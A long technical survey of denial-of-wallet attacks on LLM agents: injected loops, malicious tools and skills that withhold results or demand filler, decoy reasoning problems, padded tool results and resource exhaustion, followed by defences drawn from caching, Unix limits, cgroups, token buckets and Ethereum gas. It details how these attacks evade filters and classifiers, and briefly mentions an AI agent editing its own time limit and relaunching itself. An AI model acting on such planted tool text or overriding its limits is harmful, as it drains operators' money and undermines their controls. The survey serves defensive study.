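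### Loops that ruin the task

*Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested an early, crude version of the attack, which added text to the end of a user's command telling the agent to ignore the command and keep repeating its last action. The 144 test tasks ran in an emulator, where a second language model simulated the tools. The attack raised the task failure rate from 15.3% to 59.4% when GPT-3.5-Turbo ran the agent, from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2. All three models are now obsolete, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

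This attack counted as successful when the task failed. That was a weakness if the goal was to spend someone else's money, because a user whose task fails has a reason to look at what the agent was doing.

The loop attack was also less effective when its text reached the agent indirectly. On a working Gmail agent, it succeeded 90% of the time when the text was in the user's own command, but only 20% when the text was in an email the agent read. For an agent that analysed spreadsheets, the rate fell from 85% to zero. However, an attacker who controlled the spreadsheet agent could use its output to trap a downstream Gmail agent in a loop, which worked in 80% of tests.

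Zhang, Tan and colleagues also asked the model whether the added instructions were harmful or broke its usage policy. It flagged at least 90% of instructions to steal data or cause direct harm, but none of the instructions to loop. Repeating an action isn't harmful in itself, and later attacks benefit from the same failure to flag it.

### Tools that withhold their result

Zhou and colleagues moved the attack into the tool and let the task succeed. Their malicious server offers the same function as the legitimate one and eventually returns the same answer, but first it leads the agent through several rounds of apparent progress. In each round, the model has to include long filler text in its next tool call. If the model shortens the filler, the server reports a formatting error and requests it again.

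An automated search tuned the server's wording by making small edits, trying each version on sample queries, and keeping the versions that lengthened the run without losing the answer. The researchers' handwritten version already made models write between 33,000 and 71,000 tokens per query on average, so the search mainly made the attack more reliable. With Qwen-3-32B on one benchmark, the search raised the share of queries with both a long run and a correct answer from 51% to 81%.

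The experiments used six models, 261 queries from the ToolBench benchmark and 203 from the BFCL benchmark. Each query needed only one tool, and the agent ran in a simulator with prepared tool results. The largest increase was on BFCL, where Mistral Large's output rose 658-fold, from 87 tokens per query to 57,255.

The smallest factor was 66, for Seed-32B on ToolBench. Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens under attack, far more than Mistral Large, but its factor is lower because it already wrote 1,298 tokens per query without an attack. At the illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens, the 658-fold attack costs 86 cents per query and the 66-fold attack costs $1.28.

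Depending on the model and benchmark, 76% to 96% of attacked queries led to both a long run and a correct answer. That is 2 to 19 percentage points below the normal success rate. The true loss of accuracy may be smaller, because this measure doesn't count correct answers from runs that the attack failed to prolong.

The attacked queries also took up so much graphics memory that other work on the same machine ran at about half its normal speed.

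Existing defences rarely detected the attack. One kind of filter measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, since hostile text often looks odd. The attack's text scored well below the oddest genuine tool documentation, so a filter lenient enough to accept every genuine tool would also accept the attack. Zhou and colleagues also told the model to monitor its own behaviour, and ran two safety classifiers on the full record of each run. Each method flagged fewer than 3% of attacked runs, although all of them often caught versions of the older Overthink attack, whose decoy problems are unrelated to the user's task. Safety classifiers check for dangerous content, which a slow verification procedure doesn't contain.

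Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost, but with most models the attack still succeeded without exceeding them. An attacker who can guess the cap can release the answer just before the run reaches the cap. The operator then pays close to the maximum for every query and never sees a failed task.

### The same attack in a working installation

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that users extend with "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that anyone can publish. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, built a skill that demands several rounds of "verification" before it releases harmless data such as news headlines. The revised version of the study, from November 2026, tests three commercial models in a full OpenClaw installation with real billing. It compares normal requests with the attack at three levels of intensity:

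| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Input tokens under attack | Increase | Cost per request, normal and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 to 218,697 | 4.3 to 16.4 times | $0.02; $0.08 to $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991 to 154,844 | 2.7 to 2.9 times | $0.008; $0.021 to $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354 to 310,394 | 3.8 to 5.1 times | $0.19; $0.74 to $1.01 |

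Dong and colleagues calculated the costs from list prices without cache discounts, so these figures are upper bounds. About 95% of Claude's input at the highest intensity was cached text. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the $1.01 request costs about 21 cents.

The attack requires long filler text, as in the simulator, but the models used scripts to avoid writing it all directly. DeepSeek wrote a script early in the run to generate the filler, and Gemini switched to one after writing some of the text directly. Gemini never produced more than 1,273 output tokens, far fewer than the filler alone would have needed at the highest intensity. In another version, the skill changed part of the required text at each stage to prevent the agent from reusing it, but DeepSeek read the change and updated its script. Scripting didn't eliminate the rounds, however, and each one added model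 calls that reread the accumulated history.

Claude returned the right result at the two lower intensities. At the highest intensity, it filled its context, the host compacted the history, and the run ended without the expected result. This configuration was the most expensive in the study, but the attack was not stealthy, because the user got a recovery warning instead of an answer.

The two attacks added similar amounts to the bill, even though one factor was 16 and the other 658. In its worst case, Gemini read about 205,000 extra input tokens, which cost 62 cents at the illustrative $3 per million. Mistral Large wrote about 57,000 extra output tokens, which cost 86 cents. Much of the gap between the factors arises because the studies counted different things and used different baselines. OpenClaw sends its standing instructions, tool definitions and the text of every enabled skill with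 each call, so even an ordinary request reads tens of thousands of tokens. The 658-fold increase is measured from a query for which the model wrote only 87 tokens.

The baseline doesn't explain everything, though. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, normal requests produced a few hundred output tokens, within the range of the simulator's normal queries. Under attack, output rose by a factor of only 2 to 16, compared with at least 66 in the simulator. The most likely reason is that an OpenClaw agent can use a command line to produce filler with a script, whereas the simulated tasks gave the model a single tool, so it had to write the filler itself. The lack of an automated search probably mattered less, since Zhou and colleagues got tens of thousands of tokens from their handwritten version. The studies also used different models, so the effect of scripting can't be separated cleanly from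 that of newer models.

### False errors that invite retries

An attacker can also prolong a run by making a tool appear to fail. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three agent set-ups, including ones built with OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain, two common toolkits. In all three, the host passes the tool's error message to the model and lets the model decide whether to try again. A made-up error can therefore lead the model to take another step. The two attacks above use formatting errors in this way, with the server rejecting valid requests.

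In these set-ups, the retries stop when the whole loop reaches its limit, which is 40 rounds, 40 turns or, in LangChain's case, 25 "supersteps". The model and its tools take alternate supersteps, so 25 supersteps allow about twelve rounds of tool use.

A tool can also keep an agent working by giving it false instructions that cause real errors. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes a database tool whose documentation tells the agent to perform an extra step after connecting. That step invalidates the connection, so the next query fails. The agent rewrites its code, follows the documentation again, and breaks the new connection. Agents that write and run whole programs are more exposed to this attack because they regenerate failed code automatically, whereas a person may be able to intervene between separate tool calls. But the user's query never runs, so the attack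 is as conspicuous as the one from 2024.

### Tools that lead back to one another

A loop can also run through several tools whose individual instructions seem sensible. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang et al., 2026) introduces 14 simple tools of this kind. Some require repeated confirmation, and others add side tasks such as listing unusual cases or alternative approaches. Five form a workflow for analysing and refining an answer, and the last stage sends the agent back to the first.

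They added these tools to 100 ordinary ones for a general-purpose agent, whose total token use rose by a factor of up to 14.6. They also added them to the 44 tools of Qwen-Code, a coding agent, and gave it seven programming problems. The average increase ranged from a factor of 5.5 with DeepSeek-V3.2 to 142.4 with MiniMax-M2, which went from 45,900 tokens to 6.5 million. Token use with GLM-4.6 rose by a smaller factor, 101, but reached 33.8 million per problem. Even if all of these were input tokens at $3 per million, one problem would cost about $101 without caching, compared with $1 normally.

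Lee and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 turns per session, so these totals partly reflect how long they let the loops continue. Several runs used all 1,000 turns without producing an answer. Models sometimes loop on hard programming tasks without any attack, so the researchers kept only problems that every model could solve under normal conditions.

Whether users would notice depends on the task. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy hardly changed for most models, while token use rose by a factor of 2.5 to 10.8. On a programming test, three models' accuracy fell to between 3% and 9%. Lee and colleagues argue that coding and mathematics require repeated checks, and that each check gives the malicious tools another chance to divert the agent or spoil a correct solution.

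In most combinations of model and test, adding the 100 ordinary tools to the 14 malicious ones left the increase as large or made it larger. Shortening the model's reasoning didn't help much either. The researchers tried NoWait, which does this by blocking words such as "wait" and "however". DeepSeek-V3.2 still used 15 times its normal number of tokens on one test, because NoWait shortens individual steps and the attack adds more of them.

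### Truthful delays

A reviewer could see that the text of those 14 tools orders the agent to make more calls. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need such orders. The attacker is a customer of a business that sells access to an agent for a flat fee and lets customers add tools. The attacker adds a tool that truthfully reports whether a background job, such as synchronising a staff directory, has finished, then asks the agent to confirm that the job is done before ending the task. If new updates keep arriving, the job stays unfinished and the agent keeps checking.

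The tool or the request alone has little effect. In one experiment with Qwen3.8-27B, the agent made four calls with the tool and an ordinary request, and seven with the request but no tool. With both, it made 40 calls and hit its limit. When the updates stopped after ten, it made 37 calls and ended normally.

The limit can therefore determine the amplification factor. On one office task with a limit of 200 calls, the same model made 200 instead of the usual five. Across four models and five benchmarks of business work, the average increase was about tenfold. The largest increase in the study was 94-fold, when Claude Sonnet 5 made about 2,700 requests to other software instead of 29. Every attacked run still passed the checks on the original task.

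Five scanners screened 22 of these tools and flagged none, while the best of four research detectors flagged six. Source-code review did catch the tested tools from LoopTrap, an earlier attack that matched OverServe's tenfold increase on one task.

Yu and colleagues simulated the endless updates, but a real attacker would need a service busy enough to supply them. Legitimate use is also hard to distinguish from an attack, because an honest customer might want the agent to wait for the directory too. In one test, a small change that made the tool track only the updates outstanding at the first check gave the task an end the agent could reach. The agent stopped after 22 calls even though newer updates were still coming in, but this was still several times the usual number of calls.

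### Requests that exhaust memory and disk space

An agent can also run out of machine resources while its token bill is still small. This may happen without an attacker. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents with access to email, chat and files readily started background processes with no stopping condition after harmless requests. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (USENIX Security 2026), Luo, Dai and colleagues looked for ways to cause such exhaustion on purpose. They tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of them. Fifteen of the 36 have received identifiers in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities.

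Their testing tool, AgentDoS, begins by searching an agent's source code for places where it stores data in memory or on disk. It discards places that users can't influence or where the code already limits the size. It also works out how long the data stays. If the data disappears after one exchange, an attacker would need one enormous request. If it lasts until the chat session ends, the attacker would need a long conversation, and if the agent never deletes it, a series of new sessions.

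AgentDoS then has a language model write ordinary-sounding requests that should reach a chosen place in the code. It runs them, measures the memory or disk space they use, and has the model improve the most promising ones. A test succeeds when the agent stops responding. The process took about six hours and $44 of model use per agent.

One of the vulnerable agents could download files for jobs such as literature reviews. It stopped each download after 30 seconds, which allowed roughly 300 MB, and limited the number of turns in a session, but it kept the files after the session ended. On a 10 GB disk, the default size in the experiments, 34 such downloads across several sessions would fill the disk without breaking either limit. An attacker could also stop just before the disk was full, so that an innocent user's next download would crash the agent and that user would seem responsible.

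Luo and colleagues report that AgentDoS detected 94.7% of the vulnerabilities, but this counts only the 38 they knew about. They found two of those by manually checking 103 places in the code, chosen at random from nearly 2,000 candidates that AgentDoS hadn't flagged. At that rate, the unflagged candidates would contain almost 40 vulnerabilities, and AgentDoS would have found only about half of the total. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that the true detection rate is lower than 94.7%.

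The experiments gave each agent the minimum memory and disk space it required, so larger machines would take longer to exhaust. Tighter download limits would help, but Luo and colleagues warn that an agent doing a literature review might then be unable to fetch all the papers it needs.

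## Attacks that raise the cost of each step

An attacker can also make each step of a run more expensive. One method is to have a tool return far more text than the task needs, which the host usually sends back to the model with every later call. Another is to give the model input that makes it reason or write at length before it acts.

### Large results that stay in the context

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues trace one result from a malicious search tool. A user asks an agent to find a breach report, and the model calls the tool for page one. The tool returns padded text with a mention of 200 partial matches and a suggestion to look at page two. The host adds this text to the context, so the model reads it in the next call and requests page two. Every later call includes page one and all the pages returned since.

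Such a result costs more the earlier it arrives. If a tool returns 20,000 tokens after the third call of a 50-call run, the model processes them in each of the remaining 47 calls. That adds 940,000 input tokens, or $2.82 at an illustrative price of $3 per million. The same result would cost $0.30 if it arrived after call 45.

Zhang and colleagues built six attacks of this kind. The simplest returns 400 to 1,000 tokens of padding per call and encourages the agent to call again. Others change the padding's format, spread the loop over several tools, start small and grow later, or adjust their size based on whether the agent keeps calling. The last uses little padding and asks for detailed analyses, so the model's own output becomes the main expense.

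The researchers ran 243 sessions across six model families. Some of these models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are far behind current ones. Prices were available for 69 attack sessions and nine normal ones. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, and the most expensive normal one cost $0.025. Fifty-one of the attack sessions cost more than $0.10, a spending limit that the researchers also tested as a defence. However, the ten-call run in the earlier table costs $0.42 without any attack, so a $0.10 threshold would also flag many longer legitimate runs.

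Larger results account for only part of these bills. In a separate test on two providers, Zhang and colleagues compared normal and attacked sessions that all made exactly four tool calls, which gave the host few chances to resend anything. The simplest attack cost only 25% to 31% more than a normal session, and the attack that starts small cost the same or slightly less. The expensive sessions were mostly those in which the tool also kept the agent making calls.

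A blunt attack can limit its own damage by ending the run early. On Llama 3.3, all nine runs of the simplest attack ended within two turns. The attack that started small lasted longer, and its total input, relative to the first call, was about 17 times as high.

### Keeping, deleting or summarising old results

The host could avoid much of this cost by not sending old results back in full. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two providers, Mistral and Groq, with two sets of 12 tasks. In one set, each new result repeated the important facts from earlier ones. In the other, every step returned a different record, and the agent needed all of them to finish.

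The host either kept every result in full, replaced old results with a note of their source, or replaced them with summaries. Fixed rules produced the summaries, so summarizing required no extra model call.

With Mistral as the provider, keeping full histories on the first set of tasks cost 35.9% more than deleting old results and 30.0% more than summarising them. With Groq, the differences were 22.3% and 21.2%. On the second set, agents whose hosts deleted old results solved only 2 of 12 tasks with each provider. Agents with summaries solved 10 with one provider and 11 with the other, and those with full histories solved at least 10 with each.

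Deleting the agent's history therefore cost more than it saved when the agent needed that history. On Mistral, it cut the average cost of those runs by 28%, but so few succeeded that each solved task cost at least 3.6 times as much as with the full history.

The differences in dollars were typically around a hundredth of a cent per session. They should be larger in long runs, where the model rereads each old result more often. It is less certain that summaries would work as well elsewhere. Each result in the second set contained one distinct record that the task required, which probably made it easy for a fixed rule to find the important part. With an unfamiliar tool, the host may be unable to determine what a later step will need.

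### What prompt caching saves

Prompt caching makes rereading cheaper without removing anything from the context. The discount covers only text that exactly matches the start of an earlier prompt. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single changed character ends the match, and everything after it costs the full price.

At a tenth of the normal price, the 20,000-token result from call three would cost about 34 cents over the run instead of $2.82, which is still more than five times the cost of reading it once.

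Actual savings from caching vary widely. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports that caching cut costs by 41% to 80% in a test of 500 agent sessions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those sessions used standing instructions of 10,000 tokens, which cache well if they stay the same from call to call. In one set of sessions for *Persistent Billable State*, caching cut costs by 50.2% on Mistral but only 0.9% on Groq, where 2% of the input came from the cache.

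Faults in the host can also prevent caching. Zhang, Guo and colleagues studied 120 caching faults that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In 108 of them, the agent kept working without an error, so the developers had little reason to look for a problem. In Hermes-Agent, one component reassembled the standing instructions at every turn, which raised costs by about 75%. In a separate case, PrivateGPT, an assistant for searching private documents, put the current time at the start of its instructions, accurate to a fraction of a second, so no two prompts began the same way and the cache never helped.

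Even shortening the context can break the cache. OpenClaw removed old images from the conversation after three turns, which changed text that the provider had already cached. If a host deletes 2,000 tokens from the beginning of a fully cached 100,000-token context, it saves 0.06 cents on each later call at the prices used here. But the provider must process the other 98,000 tokens again, which adds about 26 cents to the next call. The host would need more than 400 further calls to recover that cost. It is usually better to shorten a large result before the model first reads it than to keep trimming the history later.

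Caching doesn't necessarily reduce the cost of an attack relative to normal use. In the OpenClaw tests by Dong and colleagues, about 91% of Gemini's input came from the cache both in normal requests and at the highest attack intensity. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, both input bills fall by the same proportion, and the attacked request still costs 16 times as much as the normal one. Claude used the cache more heavily under attack, so the same discount lowers its ratio of attacked to normal cost from 5.1 to 3.1.

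### Making the model reason for longer

Attacks that make a model work longer are older than agents. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces them to "sponge examples", inputs that raise a neural network's energy use and response time, and to later prompts that make a language model less likely to end its answer.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that increases a model's hidden reasoning by planting decoy problems in retrieved text. The wording around a decoy gives the model a reason to solve it but limits the solution's effect to a trivial detail of the answer.

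Easier problems can make better decoys than harder ones. Three models used an average of about 21,000 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku puzzle, compared with 8,900 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that many small, checkable steps make a model more likely to keep checking its work and backtracking. Their search procedure generates new versions of a decoy and favours those that produce the longest reasoning.

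On one set of questions about short texts, the attack raised the average number of reasoning tokens used by OpenAI's o1 from 160 to 7,440, a factor of 46, and every answer was still correct. Three commercial and open-source filters for hostile prompts failed to flag the attack. Paraphrasing the retrieved text before the model read it cut reasoning to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal amount, but accuracy was 40% to 50%, compared with 60% without an attack or a defence.

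Normal reasoning also contains a lot of repetition, which makes the attack harder to recognise. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer, with no attacker involved. A monitor that stopped models whenever they rechecked an answer would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

Newer models aren't more resistant to these attacks. The 2026 revision of *OverThink* reports that GPT-5 and the older o3-mini both used about 560 reasoning tokens on normal questions, but under attack GPT-5 used 3,600 and o3-mini used 2,180. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900 tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, those 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents per question.

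The revision also tests coding agents, which still passed every unit test under attack. With the decoy in a skill file, OpenCode's reasoning rose 12.7-fold, from 722 tokens to 9,175. Codex's reasoning rose only 4.3-fold, to 795 tokens, but its other output grew from 2,657 tokens to 9,929, as the coding agents wrote extra files to solve the decoy. At $15 per million output tokens, both attacked runs cost about 15 cents. Measuring only reasoning would have missed most of the cost for Codex.

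Malicious skills can make an agent both write longer output and take more steps. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SkillBloat*, used a model to rewrite 50 genuine skills so that they required longer reports, more reference material or repeated quality checks. They tried 15 kinds of attack on each skill, refined the best one over five more rounds, and reported the version that used the most tokens. Across four combinations of agent and model, average token use rose between 5.4-fold and 10.1-fold, and the agents still completed 80% to 92% of the tasks. With GPT-5.5, the cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41.

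A typical malicious skill would probably do less damage than these averages suggest. Zheng and Chen compared the highest of about 20 attacked runs with the average of three normal ones. Token use varies between runs, so even an unmodified skill would show some amplification by this measure.

In ThinkTrap, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, the attacker is an ordinary user of a model service who looks for short prompts that produce extremely long replies. The attack doesn't need a hostile document or tool. Li and colleagues used 20-token prompts and an automated search that measured the length of each reply and generated new prompts based on those that drew the longest replies. On four of the eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, a search budget of 10,000 tokens was enough to find a prompt that produced more than 4,000 tokens. The search cost about ten cents or less.

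The company running the model bears most of the damage. Li and colleagues sent ten of these prompts a minute to a small server with four older graphics cards. After about 80 prompts, the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out.

### Limits on the output of one call

A per-call output limit restricts OverThink and ThinkTrap, which lengthen a single reply, but it resets with each call in an agent run. Zhou and colleagues found that, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per call, Qwen-3-32B wrote an average of 8,743 tokens per query under OverThink and 65,273 under their own multi-step attack. An output limit also doesn't restrict large tool results, which count as input.

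A reasoning model that reaches a tight token limit while still working on a decoy may return nothing, and the provider charges for the tokens anyway. Zheng and Chen found that capping output reduced the amplification from their malicious skills but could also stop the agent from finishing its task.

Li and colleagues had a similar problem on their small server. A limit of 1,024 tokens barely helped, and the server still slowed down at 256. Only a limit of 128 tokens kept it stable, which is too short for many useful answers. However, ten 256-token replies per minute amount to only 43 tokens per second. Ordinary users sending the same number of requests would probably have slowed this server too, so a better-equipped service could use a higher limit than the test suggests.

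On a larger server, Li and colleagues got better results by generating a fixed number of tokens for each request before moving it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running when one user attacked it, although legitimate requests for long answers took longer.

### Comparing amplification factors

The table below compares the amplification factors of attacks from this section and the previous one and shows how much of a $10 budget each attacked run would use.

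| Attack | Factor | Baseline | Cost of attacked run | Share of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded tool results | 14,293 | Input of the first call | Up to $3.40 | 34% |
| Tool that withholds its result, Mistral Large | 658 | Output with a benign tool | $0.86 | 9% |
| Decoy problem, o1 | 46 | Reasoning without the decoy | $0.11 | 1% |
| Rewritten skill, GPT-5.5 | 26 | Cost with the original skill | $5.41 | 54% |
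| "Verification" skill, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | Input of a normal request | $0.29 | 3% |
| "Verification" skill, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | Input of a normal request | $1.01 | 10% |

The costs are approximate. The 86-cent and 11-cent figures count only output or reasoning tokens, at the illustrative price of $15 per million, while the others use the studies' own prices. The $3.40 figure is the highest cost in its study and may not come from the session with the highest factor.

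The factor of 14,293 depends heavily on its small baseline, the trigger of only 2 to 10 tokens with which Zhang and colleagues started each session. Normal sessions also had high factors, with medians between 24 and 55 in five of the six model families. For Llama 3.3, the median was 42 for normal sessions and 40 for the simplest attack.

Suppose the first call in a fifty-call session reads 100 tokens and the whole session reads 14,293 times as many, or 1.43 million tokens, which cost $4.29. If the operator adds 4,900 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions to the starting context, the same attack reads 1.67 million tokens and costs $5.02. The session total is now only 335 times the first call, because the first call reads 5,000 tokens instead of 100.

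The same attack on the same model can multiply token use by different factors, depending on how many tokens the questions normally need. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, o1 used about 7,400 reasoning tokens under attack on one set of questions and 7,200 on another. The first set normally needed 160 tokens and the second 570, so the factors were 46 and 13.

An operator choosing a spending limit needs to know how much both an attacked run and the legitimate task cost. With a $1 limit, the 658-fold attack on Mistral Large would leave 14 cents for input, while the fivefold attack on Claude would exceed the limit, even though a normal Claude request costs only 19 cents.

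## Quotas, watchdog timers and metered execution in older systems

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. Operators therefore have no general way to predict when an agent's run will end, which makes it hard to choose a spending limit with confidence.

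If a checker could always predict correctly whether a program will stop, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code. This program would loop forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would loop forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so a checker that is always right can't exist.

It is easy to work out whether many programs will stop, but this is hard for most agents because each step depends on text the model hasn't written yet and on results from outside tools. A system can always check whether a program stops within a million steps, though, by running it for up to a million steps. Computer systems therefore limit the work a program can do instead of trying to predict it.

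Systems that run other people's programs would need to limit execution even if every program were certain to stop. Ethereum's white paper, the founding design document of a network that runs strangers' programs, describes a chain of 51 small programs in which each program except the last calls the next one twice. None of them contains a loop, but the last one runs 2^50 times, more than a quadrillion. The white paper concludes that the designers would have needed the same controls even if they had banned loops.

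### Unix limits

Unix and its descendants, including Linux, limit the resources that a single process (a running program) can use. The kernel, the core of the operating system, tracks this use. Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)* describes a soft and a hard limit for each resource. When a process reaches its soft limit on processor time, the kernel sends a warning signal that ends the process by default, but a programmer can write the program to catch the signal and use the remaining time to save work. Linux repeats the warning every second until the process reaches the hard limit, then kills it with a signal that no program can catch.

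An ordinary process can raise its soft limit only as far as its hard limit, which it can lower but not raise again. The AI Scientist, which sometimes edited its own time limit, couldn't have raised a hard limit without administrator rights.

These limits apply to each process separately, however. A child process inherits its parent's limits but starts its own count, so a program limited to 60 seconds of processor time that starts 100 children can use 6,060 seconds in total. Another limit restricts how many processes a user can have at once, but Linux doesn't enforce it for the administrator account.

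A limit on processor time would also fail to restrict most of an agent's spending, because the host uses almost no processor time while it waits for a model's reply, even if the reply costs a dollar.

Some of these limits have failed silently. Linux versions before 2.6.17 treated a processor limit of zero as no limit. On 32-bit machines, a standard library used to treat limits too large to store as "unlimited". Khan's catalogue has a cluster for a similar fault in agent frameworks, which sometimes drop a setting before it reaches the provider.

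### Control groups and fork bombs

Control groups, a newer Linux feature, track the combined resource use of many processes. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) explains that a new process starts in its parent's group, and that nothing inside a group can escape the limits on the groups above it. A process therefore can't get a larger allowance by starting more processes.

An administrator can choose between slowing a group of processes and killing it. When a group passes its "high" memory threshold, the kernel slows its processes and reclaims memory from them but never kills them for this reason, so usage can exceed the threshold in extreme cases. At the "max" threshold, the kernel starts killing processes if it can't reduce usage any other way. An optional setting makes it kill either the whole group or nothing, which avoids leaving a job partly running. The limit on processor time only slows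 a group. For example, a group allowed 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 has to wait for the next period once it has used its 50.

Heo recommends slowing a job as the main way to control its memory use, since this gives a monitoring program time to grant more memory or end the job. That decision is difficult because the amount of memory a job uses doesn't show whether it would benefit from more. An operator has the same problem with an agent that has spent $9 of its $10 budget. But money spent on model calls, unlike memory, can't be recovered, so slowing an agent only delays the spending unless someone uses the extra time to intervene.

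Control groups can also limit the number of processes, which protects against a fork bomb, a program that starts copies of itself, each of which starts more. If the number doubles in each round, 20 rounds produce over a million processes. Once the group reaches its limit, attempts to start another process fail. Such a limit would have contained the AI Scientist's experiment that kept relaunching itself. But a large parallel build can also hit the limit and fail halfway through.

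A fork bomb is awkward to clean up because new copies appear while an administrator is killing the old ones. Control groups have a single command that kills the whole tree, including any processes that start in the meantime.

### Token buckets

A token bucket limits the rate of requests. Its tokens are permissions to send a request, unrelated to the tokens that model providers bill for. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r per second until it is full. Each request uses one, and if the bucket is empty, the server or network device rejects or delays the request.

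In any period of t seconds, the bucket can therefore admit at most

b + r·t

requests, because it starts with no more than b permissions and gains no more than r·t. The first term allows a short burst, and the second sets the long-term rate.

If the company with the runaway accounting agent had used a token bucket that held 20 permissions and gained one every ten seconds, the agent could have made 380 calls in an hour instead of more than 15,000. At the average of $3.30 per call, that would have cost about $1,250 instead of $50,000. The slower spending would have given people time to react, but a token bucket doesn't cap the total. If nobody had noticed for a day, the bucket would have admitted 8,660 calls, for about $28,600.

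The bucket also delays legitimate bursts. If a parent agent started 50 sub-agents at once, the bucket would admit 20 of their first calls immediately and take five minutes to admit the other 30. An attacker with many accounts could avoid much of this delay if each account had its own bucket.

### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer restarts a machine when its software stops working. The timer is a counter, often a separate circuit, that working software keeps setting back to its starting value. If the software stops doing this, the counter reaches zero and triggers the restart. Engineers use these timers in devices that nobody can easily restart by hand, such as spacecraft.

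A watchdog timer is useless if a stuck program still resets it. This can happen when a programmer puts the reset in a routine that runs automatically every few milliseconds. If the main program gets caught in a loop, the routine keeps running and the timer never reaches zero.

Linux has a similar limit for real-time processes, which take priority over ordinary ones. It caps the processor time such a process can use without making a blocking call, a request that can make it wait, for example for data. According to the Linux man-pages, each blocking call resets the count to zero. A process could therefore loop forever if it kept making these calls. That is acceptable because the limit is only meant to stop a process from locking up the machine, and a process that keeps waiting gives others a turn.

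A watchdog timer would be a poor way to limit an agent's spending. An agent that checks every minute whether a build has finished would keep resetting any timer that only detects activity, and could run all night. Engineers can make a watchdog stricter by allowing a reset only after each part of the program has reported finishing its work, but for an agent, somebody would first have to define finished work. A timer can also interrupt legitimate work, because a host that restarts after an hour of silence would never complete a silent two-hour build.

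### Circuit breakers and retry budgets

A circuit breaker stops a program from repeatedly calling a failing service. Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in his 2007 book *Release It!*. Software on the caller's side counts recent failures, and after a set number, say five in a row, the breaker "opens" and blocks further calls. After a wait, it lets one trial call through. If the trial succeeds, normal service resumes, and if it fails, the wait starts again.

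Such a breaker, allowing one trial a minute, would have limited the accounting agent to about 65 attempts an hour at formatting the corrupted record. It might also have stopped the agent from formatting valid records, because a breaker usually covers a whole service. A breaker would help against the malicious tools that Zhou and colleagues studied only if it counted the tools' fake formatting errors as failures, and it would never trip on a tool that reported partial progress instead.

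Retry budgets limit repeated attempts across many requests. Google's site reliability engineers have described two limits for client programs. A client tries each request at most three times, and it retries only while retries make up less than about 10% of its traffic. If a service fails completely, 1,000 requests would lead to 3,000 attempts under the first limit alone, tripling the load on the service. Adding the second limit reduces the total number of attempts to about 1,100.

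A percentage-based retry budget works well for a server that handles thousands of requests, but a ten-call agent run would get only one retry. An operator could pool the budget across all its agents, but then a single stuck agent could use up the retries that the others need.

### Governors in shared databases

Microsoft added Resource Governor to its SQL Server database in 2008. When a user or program connects, a function written by the administrator assigns the connection to a group, and each group draws on a pool with set shares of processor time and memory. The standard maximum for processor time applies only when other pools also need processor time, so a heavy report can exceed it on an otherwise idle machine. Administrators can also set a cap that always applies.

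SQL Server has a separate limit on the processor time of a single query. By default, it only records an event when a query exceeds this limit, and lets the query continue.

Salesforce runs business software for many companies on shared servers, and it limits the resources that customers' own code can use in each transaction. These governor limits have long allowed an ordinary transaction 100 database queries and ten seconds of processor time. If the code exceeds a limit, the platform stops it with an error the code can't catch and undoes the transaction's database changes. The code can check how much of each allowance is left, so a careful programmer can make it stop early and continue in another transaction.

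A common mistake is to make one query per customer record, so code that passes a test with 50 records fails on a real list of 101. Developers learn to fetch all the records in one query, which usually reduces the load on Salesforce's servers too. But a limit on the number of queries gives them the same reason to combine lookups even when doing so doesn't reduce the load.

### How Ethereum charges for computation

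Ethereum has the most thoroughly tested system for metering other people's programs. It is a blockchain, a shared record kept by thousands of computers, called nodes, with no common owner. Anyone can store a small program, called a contract, on it or run one by sending a transaction. Every node has to run the code to confirm the result, so without metering, an endless loop in one contract could tie up all of them.

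Ethereum limits how much computation a transaction can use by charging for each operation in units called gas. The sender sets a gas limit and a price per unit, and nodes deduct payment for the full limit before running anything. Wood's *Ethereum*, an early specification, states that the limit "may not be increased later".

The Ethereum white paper gives the example of a transaction with 2,000 gas at 0.001 ether (Ethereum's currency) per unit. Nodes first deduct 2 ether from the sender. The transaction is 170 bytes long and each byte costs 5 gas, so nodes charge 850 gas before the code runs. The code then uses 187 gas, which leaves 963. The sender gets 0.963 ether back, for a total cost of 1.037 ether.

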